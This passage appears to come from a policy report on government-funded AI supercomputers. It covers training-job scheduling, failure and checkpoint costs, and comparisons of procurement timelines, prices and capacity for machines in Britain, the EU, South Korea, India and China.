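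If jobs were limited to 24 hours, a 90-day training run would need at least 90 of them. If each waited six hours in the queue, the run would take 112 days. CSCS extended its limit to 48 hours and set up a separate queue for large jobs, with spare nodes in case some failed. Each Apertus job automatically submitted the next one. CSCS could move nodes between groups of users, so it gave Apertus extra GPUs before the release deadline and kept the training running when other priority work filled most of the machine.

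Competition rules can also push a training team to run jobs that are too large. Foreman and colleagues point to INCITE, one of the two competitions, which expects jobs to use at least 20% of the machine. On Aurora that is about 2,000 nodes, eight times as many as their 2-billion-parameter model used. Spreading a small model over that many nodes requires very large batches, which made training unstable and the model worse. The rule suits simulations that need an exascale machine, but training teams often have to start with small jobs.

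A company can give one job thousands of GPUs until it finishes. Meta's Llama 3 run used 16,384 GPUs for at least 54 days, or at least 21 million GPU-hours, while Apertus used about 6 million in its main run. Companies have competing users too, but a few executives can decide which job comes first. If Oak Ridge gave all of Frontier to one job for 90 days, the job would use a quarter of the year's hours, and hundreds of scientists would have to wait.

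### Failures and the cost of saving progress

Large jobs fail often even when each part is reliable. If each node fails on average once every five years, or 43,800 hours, a job on 10,000 nodes will lose one about every 4.4 hours. With ordinary training software, a single failed node stops the whole job, so the chance of running for 24 hours without a failure is about 0.4%.

Engineers limit the damage by saving checkpoints. Saving too often wastes time on writing data, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. A standard formula for the best interval between saves is

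√(2 × time to save × average time between failures).

The table applies it to the 10,000 nodes. The last column adds ten minutes for each restart.

| Time to save | Best interval | Time lost to saving and repeated work | Total loss with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 7 minutes | 2.5% | 6% |
| 1 minute | 23 minutes | 9% | 13% |
| 5 minutes | 51 minutes | 20% | 23% |

Frontier's nodes are slightly more reliable than in this example. Graziani and colleagues found two failures per 100,000 node-hours, which is one every 5.7 years for a single node and one every 5.3 hours for the whole machine. They estimate that failures, saving and restarts take up 4.3% of Frontier's time if every job saves at the best interval. Without regular saving, the loss would be 8.6%. Both figures are low because they cover the usual mix of jobs, most of which use a small part of the machine for less than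 a day.

A simulation that used all of Frontier would fare much worse. Graziani and colleagues assume that each node saves 200 gigabytes to shared storage, which would take over five minutes for the full machine. By the formula above, saving and repeated work would then take up about 18% of the running time. Training a model requires saving far less data. Even a trillion-parameter model has at most 14 terabytes to save, which Frontier's storage could write in two or three seconds at its usual speed. The loss would be under 2%, so the time needed to find a fault and restart would matter more.

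Private clusters have no advantage in raw reliability. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on Meta's cluster, or one every 3.1 hours. That is one per 51,000 GPU-hours, compared with one per 200,000 accelerator-hours on Frontier. The Frontier figure counts only node failures, which explains part of the gap. It doesn't explain all of it, because about 78% of Meta's interruptions came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

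Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training because it had automated most of the recovery from failures. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs. By contrast, the team behind Salamandra, a Spanish family of models, had to submit a new job by hand after every error. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) estimates 215 days of training for the 40-billion-parameter model, not counting these delays.

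Recovery would have to be much faster on the reference cluster. With 100,000 accelerators, the cluster would have a failure about every two hours at Frontier's rate and every 30 minutes at Meta's. At Meta's rate, a ten-minute restart after each failure would waste a third of the machine's time. Cutting the restart to one minute would reduce the loss to about 3%.

### How far public runs are from the frontier

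Training Apertus took about a third as much computation as training GPT-4, and about one-sixtieth as much as the largest training run known in July 2025. AI companies seldom publish such figures, so the size of the newest runs is uncertain, but the size of their clusters gives a rough upper limit. If all of the Colossus 2 cluster were used for a run as long and as efficient as that of Apertus, it would perform 2.4 × 10²⁷ calculations, 360 times as many as Apertus took.

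The public machines could do much more training than they have. The next table shows how much each could complete in 90 days if one job used every accelerator and ran without interruption at the measured or estimated share of peak speed. The figure for the reference cluster is based on the same speed per H100-equivalent as the Apertus run.

| Machine | Possible calculations in 90 days | Compared with Apertus |
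|---|---|---|
| Alps | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4 times |
| Frontier | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 5 times |
| Aurora | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 7 times |
| Reference cluster | 6 × 10²⁶ | 90 times |

No change to scheduling or software can make up the difference in computing capacity between Alps and Colossus 2, which has about 137 times as much. Using the whole of Alps would have given Apertus 2.6 times as much computation, and removing every interruption would have increased that by a further factor of 1.5.

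Aurora could do nearly 500 times as many calculations in 90 days as the 2-billion-parameter AuroraGPT model needed, so limits other than the machine's capacity held the project back. Better software might double the share of peak speed, but most of the gap exists because the project used so little of the machine. The project's purpose partly explains this. ALCF's *AuroraGPT*, the project description from the center that runs Aurora, calls the work a pilot to develop methods for the scientific community. Imanol Schlag, a leader of the Swiss project, likewise said that "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

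A government could decide to change a machine's purpose and queue rules, and on Nvidia chips it could use mature training software. Getting operators with the right experience would be harder. CSCS needed months of work with its suppliers to make 4,096 GPUs run steadily, and the reference cluster would have 24 times as many. Opening the cluster in stages would let the staff learn to handle failures on the first few thousand accelerators while crews installed the rest.

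## Government-built AI supercomputers outside the United States

Britain opened its largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI, in stages. The University of Bristol started with 168 accelerators in 2024 and added 5,280 more in 2025. The project took 25 months from the government's first inquiry to general use, compared with 60 for Frontier. Britain's other large project, an exascale machine in Edinburgh, has had a host since October 2023 but still has no supplier. Germany, Finland, South Korea and China have had similarly mixed results. The largest finished machine with AI accelerators has 23,536 of them, less than a quarter of the reference purchase. Two of the buyers ordered the same chip in the same month, which makes their prices and delays easier to compare than those of the US exascale machines.

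### Isambard-AI and Edinburgh

In March 2023 the British government announced £900 million for an exascale supercomputer and an AI Research Resource, a group of AI machines for researchers. That July it asked supercomputing centers which of them could house a large AI machine within 12 months. The University of Bristol could, because it was already buying a smaller computer, Isambard 3, for a car park on the edge of the city that had up to 5 megawatts of power. The university proposed 3,000 GPUs, but the government asked for as many as 5 megawatts could run. That was 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, chips that combine a processor with an H100 GPU. According to *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024), the government made the award on 13 September and the contract with HPE followed in mid-October, so choosing a vendor took about a month.

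HPE supplied the data center as well as the computer, in factory-made modules with their own power and cooling equipment. Crews in Bristol laid a concrete base, joined the modules and connected the utilities. For the first 168 GPUs, site work began in late November 2023, trucks delivered the modules on 11 March 2024, and the computer was repeating its factory tests on 26 March. Planning permission at the science park took eight weeks, compared with at least six months in the city center. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues claim that the project took less than four months from contract to power-up, but the contract dates from mid-October, more than five months before the late March tests. Their figure fits only if it is counted from the start of site work.

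The main phase missed its target of full production by the end of 2024. The University of Bristol's *Speed in every sense* (2025) shows that its site in the car park was still empty on 3 June 2024. A year later, crews had installed all 5,280 GPUs and were starting to power them up. The university launched the machine on 17 July 2025, and general users started in August, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. That was 22 months after the contract, rather than the planned 12. The machine's TOP500 score of 216.5 petaflops was published in June, while staff were still powering it up, so HPE may have run the test at the factory.

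University of Bristol (2025) puts the cost of the facility at £225 million. That is about $300 million, or $55,000 per accelerator including the data center. Epoch AI estimates $53,000 per accelerator for the first phase of xAI's Colossus 1, which used H100s, so Britain paid no obvious premium over xAI. Electricity and staff for five or six years bring the total to more than £300 million.

Isambard-AI's first 168 GPUs were installed quickly, but researchers did not use them fully. The University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* (2025) reports that almost 60 projects had used around 100,000 GPU-hours since the start of 2025. Running continuously, the 168 GPUs could supply that in about 25 days.

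In October 2023, the government chose Edinburgh to host the same program's exascale machine, which it planned to open in 2025. The university had already spent £31 million on a new wing when a newly elected government dropped the £800 million project in August 2024, Data Center Dynamics reported. Ministers said their predecessors had announced the machine without allocating any money. In Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024), the science secretary, Peter Kyle, said the project "did not exist in the first place". The government kept £300 million for the AI Research Resource because that money was already in place, according to The Herald. Isambard-AI is part of that program and had a signed contract by then.

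*The UK can't continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing* (Coveney and Highfield, 2024) argued that the cancellation showed the need for plans that outlast a change of politicians. The government that had cancelled the project revived it ten months later with up to £750 million. Cabinet Office records (2026) show that £300 million to £330 million of this, including tax, was set aside for the computer. They also show that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the funding agency that will own the machine, had hoped to publish a tender in February 2026 and start the contract in September.

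In July 2026 UKRI instead exempted the purchase from Britain's Procurement Act on national security grounds. Under the Act, a losing bidder that sues promptly can automatically freeze the award, much as a GAO protest does in the United States. The exemption removes that risk and the duty to publish the Act's usual notices. EPCC (2026), the Edinburgh computing center, reports that the purchase began at the end of July. It expects a winner to be chosen in early 2027 and the service to be working in the first quarter of 2028.

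That schedule looks optimistic. The contract notice on Stotles, a site that tracks public contracts, gives 17 December 2027 as the completion date for the machine's hall. This leaves at most 15 weeks to install, test and open the computer, unless HPE or another vendor can start before the hall is finished. Frontier took 18 months from its first cabinet to its opening. UKRI has already closed Edinburgh's previous national supercomputer, ARCHER2, more than a year before its replacement is due. EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, called the decision inexplicable.

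| | Isambard-AI, main phase | Edinburgh |
|---|---|---|
| Request or decision | July 2023 | July 2026 (host named October 2023) |
| Contract | October 2023 | early 2027 (planned) |
| First hardware delivered | by early 2025 | — |
| First full-system run | by mid-2025 | — |
| Opening to users | August 2025 | early 2028 (planned) |
| Price | £225 million with data center and first phase | £300–330 million for the computer, up to £750 million in all |
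| Accelerators | 5,280, plus 168 in the first phase | thousands |
| Power | under 5 MW in all | 24 MW |

The designs differ too. Bristol bought AI chips and put them in modules. Edinburgh is seeking at least one exaflop at 64-bit precision for simulation, and is extending a conventional hall where cooling and electrical equipment take up about 70% of the space. These differences explain little of Edinburgh's delay so far. The site has had a large enough power supply since 2020. The project was revived ten months after it was cancelled, and the request to vendors came 13 months after that. Those 23 months are nearly as long as Isambard-AI took from start to finish.

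### JUPITER and shared funding

JUPITER, at the Jülich research center in western Germany, is Europe's first exascale machine. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the European Union and member states buy supercomputers together, bought and owns it. EuroHPC JU's *Procurement contract for JUPITER, the first European exascale supercomputer, is signed* (2023) gives a budget of €273 million for buying, installing and maintaining it. EuroHPC paid half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each. EuroHPC and Germany divide the computing time according to what they invested.

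EuroHPC signed the contract for JUPITER with the French company Eviden and the German company ParTec on 3 October 2023, within weeks of Bristol's contract with HPE for Isambard-AI. Both machines use the GH200 chip, and JUPITER has 23,536 of them, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI. JUPITER drew about 16 megawatts when it reached one exaflop.

JUPITER also cost much less per chip than Isambard-AI. The project's €500 million budget, which includes six years of operation according to ITdaily's *European Jupiter Supercomputer Inaugurated with Exascale Performance*, comes to about €21,000 per accelerator. Isambard-AI's lifetime cost per accelerator is over £55,000, about three times as much. The two budgets may not cover the same things, particularly in the data center, but the gap is so large that the size of the order and the bidding probably contributed too. EuroHPC held a nine-month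 competition and ranked bids by how much work the machine would do over its lifetime for the money. *Building JUPITER* (Herten, Badwaik and Bode, 2025) lists 12 scientific programs that the buyers used for this ranking, only two of them for AI. Bristol had about a month and was told to buy a system that would use all of a fixed amount of power.

| | JUPITER | LUMI-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Request for proposals | January 2023 | — |
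| Contract | October 2023 | August 2026 |
| First hardware delivered | by November 2024 | — |
| First full-system run | June 2025 (0.79 exaflops) | — |
| Opening to users | early access from May 2025 | 2027 (planned) |
| Price | €273 million, in a €500 million project | €387.8 million, in a €650 million project |
| Accelerators | 23,536 Nvidia GH200 | AMD MI430X, number not published |
| Power | 17 MW limit in the speed test | — |

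Partners who share the cost of a supercomputer need time to reach an agreement before they request bids. EuroHPC chose Jülich as host in June 2022, the partners signed a hosting agreement in December, and the request for bids followed in January 2023. Host selection, agreement and competition together took 16 months. The US Department of Energy took longer for Frontier, spending about 27 months on planning and procurement before it signed the contract.

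More of the delay came after the contract. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Europe's Exascale Supercomputer in Its Starting Blocks* (2023) gave 2024 as the expected launch year. But according to Helmholtz's *Next Milestone for JUPITER* (2024), Jülich signed a separate contract for the data center, funded by the federal research ministry alone, in January 2024, three months after the contract for the computer. The first of about 50 containers went onto their base that September. A single funder for both could have signed the contracts on the same day, which might have saved those three months. Oak Ridge had started preparing its building before it had a contract for Frontier.

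JUPITER reached 0.79 exaflops in June 2025 and one exaflop that November. Chancellor Friedrich Merz inaugurated it in September 2025, before it was complete. In spring 2025, Schöne, in *Jülich supercomputer Jupiter starts trial operation*, expected acceptance tests to start around May. By November they had been moved to February 2026, according to *JUPITER AI Factory gets underway* (2025). *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (September 2026) still described the machine as in the last phase of its build-up. About 5,200 of the 5,884 nodes were available for that study.

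The late arrival of Rhea, a processor from the French company SiPearl, caused a further delay. JUPITER was to have a second part built around Rhea, with about 1,300 nodes and no accelerators, but Jülich had not yet installed it in December 2025. Unlike Aurora, JUPITER did not depend on its late chip, because scientists could use the Nvidia part as a separate module.

JUPITER could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ calculations in 90 days if the whole machine ran at the speed per chip that the Apertus team achieved on the same type of accelerator. That is nine times as many as training Apertus took, and a tenth of what the reference cluster could do. But EuroHPC allocates half of the machine's time and a German body allocates the other half, so both would have to postpone other projects for such a run.

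### LUMI-AI and the planned gigafactories

EuroHPC uses the same formula for AI Factories, its program of AI computers with support services for companies and researchers. In August 2026 it signed a €387.8 million contract with the French company Bull for LUMI-AI, in Kajaani, Finland. *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the program's sixth procurement contract. EuroHPC pays half of the cost and gets half of the computing time. Finland, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland share the rest.

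The contract came 16 months after the six countries' consortium launched, and LUMI-AI is due to start operating in 2027. That depends partly on AMD's MI430X accelerator, which Rißka noted in *LUMI AI Factory* would become widely available only in the weeks and months after the contract. Oak Ridge is waiting for the same chip for Discovery, with delivery due in 2028. LUMI-AI benefits from being next to the existing LUMI supercomputer, whose staff already run AMD accelerators.

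LUMI-AI's partners have not published how many accelerators it will have. They expect it to be about twice as fast as its predecessor, LUMI, at traditional computing and about ten times as fast at running AI models. LUMI reaches 380 petaflops, so LUMI-AI will probably fall short of one exaflop at 64-bit precision. The buyers still insisted on good 64-bit performance, which a cluster used only for AI training would not need.

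Shared funding may make a project harder to cancel. Finland's government would have to break agreements with five other countries and EuroHPC to cancel LUMI-AI, whereas British ministers could cancel the Edinburgh supercomputer on their own. JUPITER continued after Germany's government changed in 2025, although most of the equipment was in place by then.

The European Commission's planned AI gigafactories would be much larger. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four sites with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, the size of the reference purchase. In April it raised the number of sites to as many as five. By June it had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest, covering 60 sites in 16 countries. EuroHPC could not support such projects until its founding law was amended. Member states approved the amendment only in January 2026, before the EU had chosen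 any site.

The EU would pay a smaller share for the gigafactories than under the half-and-half formula. It would cover up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and participating countries would have to contribute at least as much. If both paid 17%, private investors would have to cover the other 66%, or $3.3 billion of the $5 billion reference purchase. Those investors would want income from most of the machine, so public researchers would probably get a much smaller share of its time than the half that EuroHPC controls on JUPITER.

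### South Korea's tenders without bidders

In January 2025, South Korea's science ministry announced a National AI Computing Center costing up to 2.5 trillion won (about $1.7 billion), most of it in loans. The government and private partners would set up a company to build and run it. The ministry invited bids twice, with deadlines in May and June. Technology companies had shown interest beforehand, but none bid either time because the terms were unattractive.

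Three terms discouraged potential private partners. The public side would own 51% of the company, so the partners would provide nearly half of the capital without having control. The government could also require them to buy back its shares with interest, which left them with most of the loss if the center failed. Korean-designed chips were to make up half of the center's accelerators by 2030, and the partners would have had to pay for these chips even though customers who had written their software for Nvidia GPUs might not want to rent them.

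The ministry dropped the buyback and the chip requirement in September 2025 and cut the public stake to below 30%. The following month a group led by Samsung SDS that included Naver, Kakao and the telecom company KT offered to build the center in Haenam, in the southwest. The companies were evidently willing to provide more of the capital once they had control and a limit on their losses. But theirs was the only bid, so the government had no other offer to compare it with.

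| Milestone | National AI Computing Center |
|---|---|
| Decision to build | January 2025 |
| Tenders without a bid | May and June 2025 |
| Only bid | October 2025 |
| Opening | 2028 (planned) |
| Accelerators | 15,000 by 2028 and 50,000 by 2030 (planned) |
| Power | about 29 MW, then 95 MW (estimate) |

The power estimates are based on 1.9 kilowatts per accelerator, the figure for Nvidia's GB300 generation. The failed tenders delayed the project by about five months, from the end of May to late October. Under the revised plan, construction was to begin in 2026, so no part of the center was due to be in service by the end of that year.

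The South Korean government got chips sooner by putting them in existing data centers instead of waiting for a new site. In 2025 it used 1.46 trillion won from a supplementary budget to buy about 13,000 Nvidia GPUs, and chose Naver, Kakao and NHN to install and run them. This also avoided the dispute over who would own a new company. However, the chips are spread across several sites, so they can't all work on one training job.

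India's government subsidizes the use of computing, while companies provide the chips and the buildings. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with about $1.25 billion over five years, cloud providers offer GPUs at prices set through bidding, and the government covers up to 40% of the bill for approved users. By late 2025 the program had about 38,000 GPUs, at an average of around 65 rupees (75 cents) an hour. That is a quarter of the $3 assumed earlier for renting the reference cluster, although many of the program's chips are older or smaller. The program grew quickly because providers could offer GPUs they already had or were about to buy. It suits start-ups and university groups. But the total number of GPUs is a poor guide to how large a model India could train, since they belong to many companies and are in different data centers.

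### LineShine and China's unlisted machines

China's LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, took first place on the TOP500 list in June 2026 and kept it in November. A team under Lu Yutong of Sun Yat-sen University designed it, and TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) names the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center as the builder. The system ran at a measured 2.198 exaflops and drew 42.2 megawatts.

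The machine has 22,680 nodes with two LX2 processors each, according to *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper by scientists who used it. The LX2 has 304 cores based on designs from the British company Arm. *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing* (Morgan, 2026) reports that the Shenzhen center developed the LX2 with Huawei. US export controls restrict China's access to the best foreign accelerators, which a machine made only of general-purpose processors does not need.

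LineShine's lead does not extend to AI. It came fourth on the TOP500 organizers' mixed-precision test, with 7.92 exaflops to El Capitan's 16.7. Each LX2 is twice as fast at 32 bits as at 64. If the speed doubles again at 16 bits, the whole machine would peak at about 11 exaflops, equal to some 11,000 H100s. The reference cluster would be more than 20 times as fast. Per megawatt, LineShine would provide about a third as much AI computing as the first phase of Colossus 1. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if the hyperscalers submitted their systems (The Express Tribune, 2026).

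Scientists have nevertheless trained AI models on it. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes using the standard PyTorch software to train models of how atoms interact. These models are much smaller than frontier language models.

There is no reliable public date for the decision to build LineShine or for the contract. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) shows that researchers were using a 256-node pilot with LX2 chips by August 2025. The Shenzhen center unveiled the full machine in April 2026, according to *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* (2026), so going from pilot to full machine took at least eight months. Outsiders also cannot check the price or how many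 working chips the factory gets from each batch. LineShine is good evidence that China can build an exascale machine from its own processors, but it does not show how quickly or cheaply a Chinese state buyer can do so.

China probably has several other exascale machines. Morgan names OceanLight in Qingdao, with a peak of about 1.5 exaflops, and Tianhe-3A in Guangzhou, with 2.05. Neither has an official TOP500 result, because China stopped submitting its top systems during the dispute over export controls. The researchers who modeled atoms on LineShine also used the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, which they describe as an exascale system with 5,632 nodes that combine processors and accelerators. But TOP500 (2026) reported no other big Chinese system in November. The scientific papers are strong evidence that such machines exist, but the speed figures come from users or outside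 analysts.

China's state-funded AI clusters are hard to assess. Local governments and state-owned telecom companies have built many "intelligent computing centers". China Mobile, one of those companies, said in 2024 that its center in Hohhot had about 20,000 accelerators and a 16-bit speed of 6.7 exaflops, equal to fewer than 7,000 H100s. Outsiders have no benchmark result to check this against, and a center's total speed does not show whether its chips can work together on one job. In early 2025 Chinese media reported that up to 80% of newly built capacity was idle. That figure is also uncertain, but it is consistent with many local governments having built centers before they had customers.

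### From request to use

The next table leaves out LUMI-AI and LineShine, whose request dates are unknown.

| Months | Request to contract | Contract to use | Request to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 3 | 22 | 25 |
| JUPITER, early access | 9 | 19 | 28 |
| Edinburgh (planned) | 6–8 | 10–14 | 18–20 |

Prefabrication helped Bristol and Jülich because factories could build the data center while crews prepared the ground. But Bristol's 5-megawatt main phase still took a year to go from an empty car park to installed GPUs, while builders in Abilene put up two conventional buildings with 206 megawatts in 19 months. Jülich used 52 containers for a machine with a 17-megawatt limit, so the reference cluster would need about 600 containers at the same density. Newer racks pack more power into less space, but the site would still need a 200-megawatt supply. Prefabrication therefore looks most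 useful where a moderate amount of power is already available, as in Bristol, or for bringing the first few thousand accelerators of a larger cluster online.

Using standard chips made more difference. Bristol and Jülich ordered Nvidia accelerators that were about to ship in large numbers, and both had users within two years of signing. The Rhea processor delayed its part of JUPITER, and a requirement for Korean chips was one reason the Korean center attracted no bidders. A government may have good reasons to support a domestic chip, and China had little choice but to use its own. The German experience suggests putting such a chip in a separate part of the machine, so that a delay doesn't hold up the rest.

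Ministers canceled the planned Edinburgh supercomputer, which had a host, a new wing and a public announcement but no allocated money. An existing budget allocation protected Isambard-AI. Isambard-AI was also smaller and further along, so the British cases can't show how much the allocation mattered by itself. Still, a vendor deciding whether to reserve chips for a government will consider whether the money has been allocated.

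Private partners also consider how much they could lose. In South Korea, they refused a minority stake that came with a duty to buy the government out, then bid for a majority stake without that duty. India's providers need little persuading because they keep their chips and can rent them to other customers. Private investors would pay about two-thirds of the cost of 100,000 accelerators for a European gigafactory, and Argonne wants at least $6 billion in private money for a center of the same size. In both cases, the public partners will have to decide how much computing time, and how much control over it, to give up in return.
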